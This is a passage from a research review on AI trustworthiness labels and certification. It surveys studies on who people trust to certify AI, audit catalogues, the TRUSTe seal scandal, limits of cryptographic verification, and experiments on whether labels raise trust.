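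Fischer and colleagues generalise from such remarks that labels are a starting point for experts and no substitute for hands-on testing. They name responsible authorities and personal experience as apparently the two largest sources of trust. Personal experience is broader than testing because it includes months of ordinary use without deliberate checks. The preprint adds that interviewees usually did not specify whether their reasons for trust concerned labels or AI systems. The ranking therefore mixes trust in labels with trust in AI systems, which the data scientist had kept separate.

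The data scientist's remarks partly support the idea that people with skill and access test AI systems themselves, while people without them rely on labels. She had no trouble trusting models in her own work, because she decided which kind to use, but said she would have the least trust as a user of AI. Her skill was the same in both roles, and only her control over the system differed. The development engineer fits the idea less well, because he had trained models himself and still welcomed a label that professionals had approved.

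Most participants in Jin and colleagues' interviews wanted to be told a system's accuracy before they would trust it, but some wanted to see it perform. Two of these had no technical knowledge of AI. One, who had sales experience, suspected that a video of a self-driving car might be made just to attract buyers, and wanted a test drive. The other said that information would not be enough because the obstacle was emotional, and that they would have to be in such a car to learn to trust it.

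Other participants were content to rely on somebody else. One said of the diabetes tool that an explanation would be no use to a person without medical training, and that the accuracy figure would be enough. Another would trust such a tool more if a health authority like Health Canada supported it. For the house-pricing website, a third relied on the company's reputation and on how other people felt about it.

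Jin and colleagues point out that people who test a system need something to compare its answers with, either their own judgement or a reliable outside source. This may explain the lay participants' choices better than their skill with AI does. A passenger can notice that a car brakes too late without knowing how its software works, but a person given an estimated diabetes risk of 80 per cent cannot tell whether 40 would have been closer. A machine-learning engineer with a nut allergy is no better able than other travellers to check a menu in a language she cannot read.

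On this reading, people would prefer to test a system when they can recognise a wrong answer, and would look for a label or an accuracy figure when they cannot. The evidence for this comes from very few people. Jin and colleagues say that "some" participants wanted to try the system and quote two of them, both on the self-driving car, where a test drive is already a familiar part of buying. Fischer and colleagues quote one person who would rather test. Even if they had drawn their 16 practitioners at random and given each of them the same choice, one in 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 30 per cent.

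The other two sets of interviews add little on this point. Scharowski and colleagues asked about the benefits and drawbacks of a label but did not offer a trial as an alternative, so their participants' silence about testing does not mean they preferred the label. The experts in Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues' study were sceptical of certification, but they asked for a more rigorous process, and OwnYourAI does not report that they would rather run their own tests.

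Lay people have also gained easier access to AI systems since Jin and colleagues recruited their participants in 2019. Few could ride in a self-driving car then, and ChatGPT, which lets anyone with a web browser question a general-purpose AI system, appeared only in 2022. A lay person asked today might think of testing sooner because it now takes a minute and is free.

People may also not do what they say they would do. Jin and colleagues showed their participants drawings on cards, and Fischer and colleagues used labels and documents. The start-up head never had to decide whether testing a model was worth an afternoon, and the participant who wanted a test drive never got one.

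## Studies of trust in the label itself: issuer, content and audit

Many of the practitioners who wanted an independent body to issue AI labels struggled to name one. Two experiments with larger samples asked people to judge specific issuers and certificates, and so show which issuers people tend to trust. Whether an issuer deserves that trust depends on how it audits and how often it repeats its checks.

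### Who should certify AI

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, recruited 404 adults in the United Kingdom who matched the population in gender, age and ethnicity. Participants watched a 90-second film about AI, then read that a certifying body would test AI decisions against standards from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Each participant judged only one kind of body: the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial auditor, or the company itself, which would declare that it met the standard.

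Participants rated how much they would approve of that body certifying eight uses of AI, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval). There were two uses from each of four domains: social policy (such as allocating social housing), safety (such as deciding where to send police), health (such as reading medical scans) and finance (such as pricing insurance).

| Certifying body | Participants | Mean approval | Standard deviation |
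|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| NGO | 102 | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial auditor | 100 | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company itself | 102 | 4.17 | 1.76 |

The government scored significantly higher than the commercial auditor and the self-declaring company, but its lead over the NGO could be due to chance. Its lead over the company was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. If one person rated the government and another rated the company, the first would give the higher rating roughly six times in ten.

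The government's advantage over the two profit-making options appeared only in health and safety. In social policy and finance, approval of the four bodies did not differ reliably. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people see the British government as expert in health and safety because its agencies already regulate those areas.

Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because it had the lowest trust in government in Europe, so the preference for government as a certifier may be stronger elsewhere. The preference is still surprising given two earlier surveys they review, in which people trusted universities most to develop AI and governments least or nearly least. Those surveys asked mainly about building AI, and people may want the government to inspect a technology they would not want it to build. The study did not offer universities as a certifier, so it cannot show whether people would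 have preferred them to the government.

The most awkward result for label designers is that outside audits and company self-declarations, at the bottom of the table, scored within 0.02 points of each other. An outside audit costs money and is meant to be more credible than a company's own word. Participants may have assumed that a self-declaring company had an ethics board or similar internal controls. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described every issuer as testing against the same international standard, which made a self-declaration sound much like an audit.

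The study measured approval of a certifier, and participants never saw a label. Someone can think certification is the government's job and still doubt that the government would do it well.

### Which features of a certificate count

Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, compared how much the issuer and other features of a certificate matter. They ran two conjoint experiments with 203 participants in Germany, using high-risk and low-risk applications of AI. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of a product at once and infer from people's answers how much each feature counts.

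The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy an application seemed. Certification frequency and criteria had moderate effects, while a code of conduct or self-certification made almost no difference.

This ranking depends partly on which options the researchers included. Analysts usually measure a feature's importance as the gap between the ratings of its best and worst options, divided by the sum of the gaps for all features. Suppose changing the issuer can move a rating by 2 points, and changing the frequency or the criteria can move it by 1 point each, so the issuer accounts for 50 per cent of the total. If the researchers dropped the least trusted issuer and the issuer's gap shrank to half a point, its share would fall to 20 per cent, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

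Self-certification did badly in Germany but tied with commercial auditing in Britain. The studies' formats may explain this, though the countries and questions also differed. Participants in the German conjoint experiment saw many versions of a certificate and could notice what distinguished them, whereas each British participant judged only one certifier. Blösser and Weihrauch's pilot study supports this explanation, because its 302 participants rated all the certifiers and the ratings differed more between certifiers than in the main study. Shoppers usually see one product page with one mark on it, which is closer to the main study. They may therefore trust a self-awarded mark more than they would if an independent mark appeared beside it. Most CE markings under the AI Act would be self-awarded.

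The German participants' trust also depended on what the certificate covered. For high-risk uses, they trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, they trusted a certificate for the management system most. Perhaps people with little at stake only want to know that a company is respectable.

*Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Insight & Strategy published by the UK government, similarly found that most people did not want detailed information before trusting an AI system and relied on shortcuts such as certification. They wanted to know more when the use was riskier. A single short label is therefore likely to work better for a music app than for a diagnostic tool.

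### What older web seals teach

Research on the privacy and security seals of online shops is much older, and its results conflict. Lins and colleagues list studies on both sides in their work on how to present certifications. K. Kim and Kim (2011) found that seals raised perceived assurance, the belief that a company protects its users' data, but D. J. Kim, Ferrin and Rao (2008) found no significant effect on trust.

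Both could be right, because a shopper may believe that a company encrypts her card number and still doubt that it will send the goods. But the list also includes studies in which seals did not raise perceived assurance and others in which they did raise trust, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole conflict.

Some shoppers may not have known about the seals. Kim, Steinfield and Lai (2004) noted in *Revisiting the role of web assurance seals in consumer trust* that the evidence conflicted even on how many people were aware of the seals.

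The tipping point that Adam and colleagues found could also explain the conflicting findings, since two teams could test the same seal and get opposite results if one used a crude website and the other a polished one. Part of the evidence for the tipping point comes from a field experiment with up to €4 million in real sales at stake, which helps check the results of studies that use imaginary shops. If AI labels work the same way, the well-known companies that can most easily afford one may gain the least from it.

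These explanations allow for a seal that has no effect, but Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, asked whether a seal could do harm. They showed 757 people in the United States a website for an invented cloud storage service, which carried an invented seal called Trusted Cloud. All but a control group then read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not.

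Only the article that was favourable about both the seal and the issuer stood out. Its readers believed the seal and trusted the issuer significantly more than readers of any other version, so one unfavourable point was enough to lower both belief and trust. Participants who read that the seal was reliable but the issuer was not credible rated the seal as no more reliable than did those who read that both were bad.

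The choice of article explained about 9 per cent of the variation in disbelief in the seal and 7 per cent of the variation in mistrust of the issuer. These are moderate effects for a few paragraphs of text. The researchers also used a statistical model to trace how doubts spread from one party to another:

| If a participant was one standard deviation higher on | The model predicts a change in | Standard deviations |
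|---|---|---|
| Seeing the seal as unreliable | Disbelief in the seal | +0.68 |
| Seeing the issuer as not credible | Mistrust of the issuer | +0.49 |
| Mistrust of the issuer | Mistrust of the storage company | +0.29 |
| Disbelief in the seal | Feeling protected by the company | −0.25 |

Suspicion of the company's motives accounted for part of the last two links. Participants who doubted the seal or its issuer were more likely to think the company was using the seal to manipulate them. In this reverse form of trust transfer, doubt about the issuer passes to the company that displays its seal. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the articles, because the researchers assigned the articles at random but only measured the attitudes. A generally suspicious person may mistrust both the issuer and the company without one causing the other. The researchers adjusted for cynicism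 and similar traits, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Every participant in the experiment by Lins, Greulich and colleagues saw a website with a seal, including the control group, which just did not read an article. The experiment therefore shows that a discredited seal does worse than a respected one. It does not quite establish the "boomerang effect" they describe, in which a seal achieves the opposite of its purpose, because no group saw the website without the seal.

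### What happened when an issuer stopped checking

The unfavourable articles imitated real scandals, including one at TRUSTe, the issuer of privacy seals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The seals stayed on the websites in the meantime. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The final order from the FTC (2015) bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies or which companies take part in its programmes.

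Visitors to these websites could not tell that a recheck had been skipped, because a seal looks the same whether the last audit was a month ago or four years ago. TRUSTe began skipping the checks in the same year that it publicly defended its processes as rigorous.

Other parts of TRUSTe's record had already given grounds for doubt. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. One case suggests that this low rate of punishment was not due to members' good behaviour. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints against Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

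Edelman's explanation is that issuers collect fees from the companies they certify. An issuer that raises its standards loses renewals and new applicants immediately, while the damage to its reputation from low standards comes later, if at all. The same incentive applies to any AI label whose issuer depends on applicants' fees. Such an issuer is not necessarily lax, since a large testing company also has a reputation to protect in other markets, but readers have reason to ask how many applicants fail and how many holders later lose the label.

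### Trying out an audit catalogue on a real system

An honest issuer can still award unreliable labels if its audit method is poor. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tested the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer by trying to certify an existing system. They chose the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a riot. A webcam photographs the viewer, a small neural network classifies the face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised, and the result determines how the film continues.

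Under the catalogue, auditors first describe the system, its boundary with the surrounding software, and its life cycle. They then rate the risk in each of six areas. For RIOT, Autischer and colleagues rated the risk as medium for fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control, and as low for transparency and for safety and security. In a full audit, they would then have worked through detailed questions on every area that needed attention and looked for conflicts between areas, but they limited the trial to reliability and fairness.

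The software could not be certified for reliability or fairness as it stood. It performed well enough for its purpose, but its reliability needed more work because nobody had fully documented it or tested how it performed under difficult conditions. Fairness was a bigger problem because the developers had not specified which groups of people the software should treat equally or how to measure whether it did.

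The catalogue exposed these gaps, which counts in its favour. But RIOT was an unusual case for certification because its development team had moved on. Its makers had also not disclosed which model the installation used, so the researchers had to assume. A company seeking a certificate would supply the missing records, fix some faults and try again.

The catalogue relies almost entirely on documents. Auditors may look at the code, but none of the questions address it directly. This helps companies that want to keep their code secret, but it also means that a faulty system could pass the audit if its documents were convincing. Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough but slow, with many near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. Without such guidance, two careful auditors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

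They considered two alternatives. The first, from the testing organisation TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, gives more technical guidance, but its full catalogue is not public, so outsiders can neither use it nor judge how strict it is. The second, by public audit offices in five European countries, groups related questions together and might be quicker, but it has fewer step-by-step instructions and would probably need more experienced auditors.

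A trial on one system cannot show how often bad systems pass an audit against a catalogue. Measuring that would require several teams to audit the same set of systems, including some with known faults, and researchers to count the faulty ones that passed. Readers could then apply Bayes' rule using measured award rates, which they currently have to guess.

The quality of the documents also limits the audit, and developers often publish too little detail. *From Claim to Check* (2026) examined 61 claims that 12 developers made about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run. An outsider could directly verify only 21 per cent of the claims from the published information. For the rest, the wording was often ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat it.

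Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, assessed 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports and found 38 per cent well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26 per cent well supported and 28 per cent unsubstantiated. An auditor who read only the public documents would add little assurance beyond the developer's own statements, though one with access to the company could ask for the missing evidence. A claim that outsiders cannot check may still be true.

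### When a verified claim misleads

Some researchers want to rely less on auditors and documents and more on proof. One tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can show that a particular program ran there without interference. Another is a cryptographic proof, which can show a company carried out a computation correctly without revealing its model or data. Both could let a company prove a claim about its AI while keeping its trade secrets.

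But a true claim may be narrow. Lecture slides from Aalto University (2026) in Finland describe the limit of protected hardware as "garbage in, attested garbage out". The chip can confirm that a translation app ran exactly as written, even if the app makes mistakes. The slides also point to work that runs quality tests inside the protected hardware, which provides evidence about performance, but only on the chosen tests.

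Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue more broadly against current cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about AI. To use these methods, researchers first have to turn a messy social question into something they can compute. Paris and colleagues argue that this step rests on unexamined assumptions and repeated fallacies, which create loopholes that dishonest companies can exploit. People then trust a verification process that does not deserve it.

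Suppose, for example, that a company wants to prove that its hiring software treats men and women alike. It produces a valid cryptographic proof that the software's error rates for the two groups differ by less than one percentage point on a test set. However, the company chose the test set and left out people returning from parental leave, on whom the software does badly. The public reads "verified as fair", and an applicant returning from two years of parental leave has less reason to trust the result than she thinks.

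Paris and colleagues did not study consumers or seals, but users of ordinary seals similarly read a narrow claim as a broad one. In a survey cited by Lins, Greulich and colleagues, more than half of consumers wrongly thought that a seal's issuer approved of the company's business practices. Proof cannot correct that kind of error, and may make it worse if people take "mathematically proven" as a guarantee of everything.

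This is a reason to state verified claims more carefully, but a poor reason to abandon verification. Without it, a company could lie about its error rates as well as choose a flattering test. Verification does harm overall only if people relax their caution more than the proof justifies, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do. Paris and colleagues also want to keep verification, and call for rigorous processes that combine technical and non-technical checks.

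### How supporters of certification reply

Supporters of verification and certification accept much of this criticism and propose changing what schemes certify and who sets their aims. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026), a position paper, argues that permission to deploy an AI system should depend on verifying it for a specific use. A model may do well at one task and badly at a similar one, so general approval could cover tasks it does badly. The paper proposes combining tests of behaviour with independent review, input from the people affected and evidence about the model's inner workings. It also points out that society has long supervised human experts without being able to see how their minds work.

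Naming the approved use on the label would narrow the gap between what an auditor checks and what a reader assumes. "Approved for translating menus for people with food allergies" leaves less room for misunderstanding than "trustworthy AI". It also fits the German participants' preference for certifying the application when the risk is high. But somebody must still decide which dishes, languages and errors the test should cover, and Paris and colleagues expect problems at that step.

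In its recommendations for building a market for AI certification, the Responsible AI Institute argues that governments, rather than standards committees, should decide which social objectives AI ought to serve. It wants governments to state those objectives and hire people who understand AI. It also suggests that governments could create demand by buying certified systems or by making certification compulsory for high-risk uses.

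Compulsory certification would stop bad providers from staying out of the scheme, but it would not remove the conflict of interest that Edelman described and could make it worse. If every provider needs a certificate and may choose its own auditor, the most lenient auditor has the most to gain. Governments would also have to either control who may audit or assign auditors to providers, and publish how many applicants fail.

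### Why labels go out of date

An accurate label can become wrong without fraud or a careless audit, most obviously when the system changes. Autischer and colleagues note that retraining on new data can alter how an AI system behaves, so auditors have to keep re-evaluating it. A refrigerator, by contrast, is sold with the same motor and insulation that the laboratory tested for its energy label.

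A label can also become outdated while the system stays the same. A translation app with last year's vocabulary makes more mistakes as restaurants add new dishes to their menus. Criminals find new ways to attack software that once passed a security test. If a label grades a model against its rivals, as the Dortmund prototype does, a green icon is no longer deserved once better models come out. Issuers also revise their criteria, so two services may carry the same mark after passing different tests.

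A label that lasts three years, like the Digital Trust Label, may remain valid through several versions of the system it was awarded to. Audits during the term help only if they are as frequent as the updates. If a provider replaces its model every six weeks and has it audited once a year, users spend 46 weeks of the year with models that no auditor has examined.

How much this matters depends on what the label certifies. A company's encryption and its procedure for handling complaints may stay the same through several changes of model, but an accuracy figure applies only to one model on one test. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *AI Certification* argues in defence of certification that schemes focused on people and institutions can stay relevant for longer, because the roles of companies, managers, employees and governments change more slowly than the technology. It adds that schemes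 can include a procedure for updating their criteria.

This advice conflicts with what people want from a label when the stakes are high. Certificates for the organisation last longest, but Kahdan and colleagues' participants put more trust in certificates for the application, which go out of date soonest. An issuer could offer a long-term certificate for the company's procedures and a short-term one for its system's performance. The issuer would then have to repeat the performance tests after every significant update, and a small provider might respond by updating less often, even when an update would fix errors.

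A provider could use cryptographic proofs or protected hardware to prove that the model answering a customer is the one the auditor tested. These methods are better suited to showing which model is running than to showing that it is fair. According to the Aalto slides, they scale poorly and outsiders still need to inspect the code. A simpler remedy is to print the audited version number and the audit date on the label. The traveller could then compare that version number with the one in the app's settings, which would work if the company changes the number whenever it changes the model.

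## Scenario experiments: whether a label raises trust in a described system

Printing an audit date on a label is worthwhile only if labels affect what readers think of a system. Researchers have mostly tested this with scenario experiments, in which people rate a system they have only read about. Labels clearly raised trust in some of these experiments and made almost no difference in others.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

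Scharowski and colleagues followed their twelve interviews with an online survey of 302 Swiss adults, whose mix of ages and genders matched the census. Each participant chose one high-stakes scenario (a medical diagnosis, a job application or a loan) and one low-stakes scenario (music recommendations, route planning or the price of a used car). In the job scenario, a system called MyJob takes an applicant's CV and personal details and decides whether to invite them to an interview. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, answered questions about it and rated the same two systems again, knowing this time that both had the label.

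In the high-stakes scenarios, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5, and willingness to use the system rose from 52.9 to 61.3. In the low-stakes scenarios, average trust rose from 66.7 to 73.3, and willingness to use the system rose from 71.5 to 76.1. With 302 people, each of these rises is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Scharowski and colleagues describe the effects as small for low stakes and medium for high stakes, with values of Hedges' g between 0.27 and 0.51. Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, so it depends on which standard deviation is used. These values correspond to the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Calculated this way, the rise in trust is almost the same for high stakes (0.51) and low stakes (0.50). Experiments with separate groups usually divide by the standard deviation of people's ratings instead. Using the standard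 deviation of the first ratings, the effects are 0.30 for high stakes and 0.27 for low stakes, so the label's effect was modest compared with how much participants already disagreed.

Participants were more enthusiastic when the researchers asked them about labels directly. About 81 per cent preferred an AI system with a label, and 71 per cent said they would be more likely to accept its decision. Only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, while 21 per cent said it did not and the rest could not say. Some people were therefore more likely to accept a labelled system's decision without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label at the time, contributed CHF 2,500 towards the cost of the sample but had no part in designing or analysing the study.

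*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared separate groups of people. The experiments used seven-point scales to measure cognitive trust (the belief that a system is competent) and affective trust (the belief that it has good intentions, such as caring about the user's well-being). In the first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media read about a system called MyJob, and half of them also saw a simple label for trustworthy AI with an explanation of what it meant. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use the system by 1.10.

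The second experiment had 232 participants and added a more detailed label. This label listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as transparency, drawn up by an expert group advising the European Commission. Compared with no label, the simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. In a direct comparison, both kinds of trust were higher with the detailed label than with the simple one. The detailed label's advantage for intention to use is less certain, because de Almeida and colleagues estimated the effects separately, at 2.46 for the detailed label and 2.21 for the simple one, and did not test the difference directly.

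This result goes against earlier advice to keep AI labels sparse. But the longer label listed only the names of the requirements, with no test results, so participants trusted MyJob more without learning more about how it had performed. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a master's dissertation (Glaum, 2024), had already described what appear to be the same two experiments, so it does not count as independent confirmation. It also reports that participants considered transparency the most important of the seven requirements.

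The team recruited 846 people for the third experiment, nearly all living in the United Kingdom, using quotas for gender, age and ethnicity. The experiment used the detailed label and added low-stakes systems that recommend music or television series. With the label, cognitive trust averaged 5.06, compared with 4.27 without it, and intention to use was 4.04, compared with 3.40. Participants saw the high-stakes decisions as more consequential, but the label's effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes systems.

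The rises are easier to compare as a share of each scale's range, which is 100 points in the Swiss survey and six points on a 1-to-7 scale. The figures from de Almeida and colleagues are for cognitive trust.

| Experiment | Label | Rise in trust | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | Digital Trust Label | 9.1 | 9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | Digital Trust Label | 6.6 | 7% |
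| De Almeida and colleagues, first | Simple | 0.95 | 16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | Simple | 2.06 | 34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | Detailed | 2.63 | 44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third | Detailed | 0.79 | 13% |

The same simple label on the same hiring system had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (0.52 to 1.38 and 1.75 to 2.36). Both samples came from social media and consisted mostly of young people living in Germany. In the third experiment, the detailed label had less than a third of its earlier effect. That experiment is the best guide of the three because its sample was the largest and the closest to a general population, but the results vary too much to quote any single figure as the effect of a label.

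*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded label on 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria. Each person rated 16 products, shown as pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Most products carried a red, yellow or green traffic light showing how well they met the same seven European requirements, and the others had no label. The colours were paired with the pictures at random, so the look of a particular fridge cannot explain the results.

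Trust, acceptance and intention to use all increased from red to yellow to green. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a higher level. Pfeuffer reports a Bayes factor for trust of more than 10 to the power of 231, meaning the ratings are that many times more probable if the colours matter than if they don't. This makes it nearly certain that the colours had some effect, but the Bayes factor doesn't measure how large the effect was.

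She deliberately did not tell participants how a product earned each colour. They gave weight to the label without knowing how strict it was, although signalling theory treats strictness as the main reason to believe a label. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 102 people, for a label that covered only data security and privacy. A version of the label in words produced more trust than the traffic light, but participants would pay more for products with the traffic light.

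### Experiments in which labels changed little

In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect participants' trust in AI systems. Trust did increase if participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood verification seals less well than the others, but wanted verification the most. The later study of automated financial advisers by some of the same researchers had a similar result.

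Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, studied a label in a looser sense, as a word used to describe a system. Each of 478 participants read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", attributed to experts, and then three cases in which AI helps a driver with planning, parking or steering. They rated how accountable the AI was, how much it was to blame, and how confident they would feel driving or learning to drive with it.

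The choice of word made no clear difference to any of these ratings. On a five-point scale, for example, average confidence in driving was 3.42 with "trustworthy" and 3.50 with "reliable". Participants then answered eight general questions about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made them more likely to agree that the technology would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being. It did not affect their general trust, belief in the technology's competence or intention to use it.

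Neither of the two positive results is strong. Even if a word has no effect, eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive. The result for ease of use was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The result for well-being would still be significant (p = 0.003), but the definition of trustworthy AI had mentioned caring about ethical norms, and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may have picked up this wording.

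The experiment is also weak evidence about whether certification works. It had no group without a label, so it could not show whether the two words raised trust equally or not at all. Participants saw no seal, and nobody claimed to have audited the car. The study shows that companies gain little by choosing "trustworthy" over "reliable", but it does not contradict the finding that an awarded label can raise trust.

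### What a label does to systems without one

In a voluntary scheme, most systems will have no label, at least at first, and people have to decide for themselves what a missing label means.

In their third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues asked everyone to rate two systems. One group saw one system with a label and one without, while the other group saw two systems without labels. Both groups rated the same unlabelled system, and the group that also saw a labelled one gave it lower ratings. Cognitive trust averaged 3.92 in that group and 4.21 in the other, and intention to use averaged 3.03 and 3.32. These differences are just under a quarter of a standard deviation. Affective trust was also slightly lower, but chance could explain that difference.

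People in the group that saw a label rated their cognitive trust 1.15 points lower for the unlabelled system than for the labelled one. About 0.79 points of that gap arose because the label raised trust in the labelled system, and 0.06 points match the small drop between systems in the group that saw no labels. Only the remaining 0.3 points or so are a penalty for lacking a label when another system has one.

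The order in which participants rated the systems also raises doubt about whether comparison caused the penalty. The researchers randomised the order, and their description suggests that half of the participants may have rated the unlabelled system first. Those participants could not yet have compared it with a labelled one, so a penalty caused by comparison should have appeared only in the other half. The researchers found no such difference by order.

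In Pfeuffer's study, by contrast, participants rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label, and they were rather unwilling to use either kind. Without a label or advertising, average trust was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and intention to use was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Pfeuffer found the same match in an earlier experiment, but its participants rated all the unlabelled products before they saw any labels. They might have chosen middling answers because they had nothing to compare the products with. In the later experiment she mixed labelled and unlabelled products, and the match remained, so a lack of comparison cannot be the whole explanation.

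Pfeuffer calls this a bias, because people had no grounds for assuming the unlabelled products were moderately trustworthy. It could also be a sensible guess. Suppose a buyer would rate red products 1.5, yellow ones 2.5 and green ones 3.5, and thinks an unlabelled product is equally likely to deserve each label. The buyer's best rating is then the average, 2.5. Participants had no reason to think the unlabelled products had failed a test. The guess becomes a mistake if companies can choose whether to show their result, because those with red products have the most reason to hide it.

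With these invented ratings, a company with a red product would gain one point by leaving the label off, and a company with a yellow one would gain nothing by showing it. Shoppers would then see mostly green labels and overrate products without a label. This supports Pfeuffer's proposal to make graded labels compulsory, whether or not shoppers are biased.

The two teams' results are compatible. The British participants read that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", which sounds a little like a failure, and the only label they saw was favourable. The German speakers read no such statement and saw as many red labels as green ones, so unlabelled products looked worse than some products and better than others. A real app store would be like the British experiment in showing mostly favourable labels. But an unlabelled app's listing normally wouldn't mention certification,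 so the penalty for having no label could be smaller than 0.3 points.

### Why the results differ

Scharowski and colleagues had no control group. They compared the same people's ratings before and after reading about the label, so anything else that happened in between could have raised the second rating. People might have come to trust the systems more just by thinking about them for longer. The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues allows a rough check, because about half of its participants rated two systems in a row without seeing a label. Their cognitive trust fell by 0.06 points from one system to the other and their affective trust by 0.09.

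This check is imperfect because respondents rated two different systems and read nothing about data protection in between, but it gives no sign that ratings rise on their own. The lack of a control group cannot explain why some studies found an effect and others did not, since de Almeida and colleagues used control groups and found larger rises than the Swiss survey.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Between the two ratings, Scharowski and colleagues asked people whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision. Anyone who said yes would have seemed inconsistent if they then gave the labelled system the same rating as before. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people saw every colour several times and could easily work out that green was supposed to do better than red.

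If this were the main reason for the rises, they should have been small in the first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, where each person saw only one version of MyJob, but they were the largest of all. Using separate groups does not remove the problem completely, though. In the third experiment, the text beside the label said that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Someone asked whether the system is competent just after reading this may agree because the text has supplied the answer. De Almeida and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the label had worked as intended.

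Half of the products in Pfeuffer's study came with an advertising line, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." for a voice assistant. These lines had no effect on trust, acceptance or intention to use, and the labels did not change what people later thought of the brands. Participants who were simply trying to be helpful might have raised those ratings too, so the results are weak evidence that participants were doing more than that. The evidence is weak because an advertising line is a less obvious hint than a traffic light, and each brand had appeared only once. Participants' guesses about what the study was testing probably enlarged some of the effects. But people in any study of seals can guess that a seal is meant to reassure them, so guessing does not explain why Wischnewski and colleagues found no general effect.

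Trust in the issuer may better explain why only some studies found that labels raised trust. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals were associated with higher trust among people who trusted the issuer, as trust transfer predicts. The studies that found rises had given their labels respectable backing. Besides the panel of experts, de Almeida and colleagues mentioned a specialised foundation and criteria from a European Commission expert group, and Pfeuffer also described her criteria as the Commission's. Average trust would rise if most participants respected these bodies, but it might not change in a sample divided over the issuer, even though the label raised some people's trust.

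None of the studies in which a label raised trust measured trust in the issuer, so they are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. The evidence from Wischnewski and colleagues is also limited, because people who trust institutions may be trusting in general and would perhaps have trusted the AI system anyway. Pfeuffer found that people who trusted AI more in general gave higher ratings even to products without a label. Researchers would have to assign issuers at random to rule this out. The Trusted Cloud experiment came close, but it tested cloud storage rather than an AI system.

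Wischnewski and colleagues favoured the tipping-point account, in which a label does nothing for a system that people already trust enough. The Swiss figures look more like a gradual decline in the label's effect than a sudden stop. Trust rose more in the high-stakes scenarios, where it had started lower, which seems to fit the tipping-point account, but ratings that start higher also have less room to rise. The label closed a similar share of the gap between the starting rating and 100 in both kinds of scenario. For trust, it closed 18 per cent of the gap in the high-stakes scenarios and 20 per cent in the low-stakes ones. For willingness to use, the figures were 18 and 16 per cent.

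Averages could still hide a threshold, since some individuals may have passed it and others not. Sorting the Swiss participants by their first rating would not reliably show whether there was one. Even without a label, people who happened to rate unusually low the first time would tend to rate higher the second time, and people who happened to rate unusually high would tend to rate lower. Without a control group, this pattern could be mistaken for the effect of a label that raises trust only among doubters.

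Two other results count somewhat against the tipping-point account. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, cognitive trust without a label was about 0.35 points lower for high-stakes systems than for low-stakes ones, but the label raised it by the same amount for both. This is a weak test because the gap was small. Pfeuffer found that people with more general trust in AI rated unlabelled products higher and also responded more strongly to a green label, whereas the account implies they should have responded less. However, trust in these products was generally low, so few people may have been above a threshold, if there was one.

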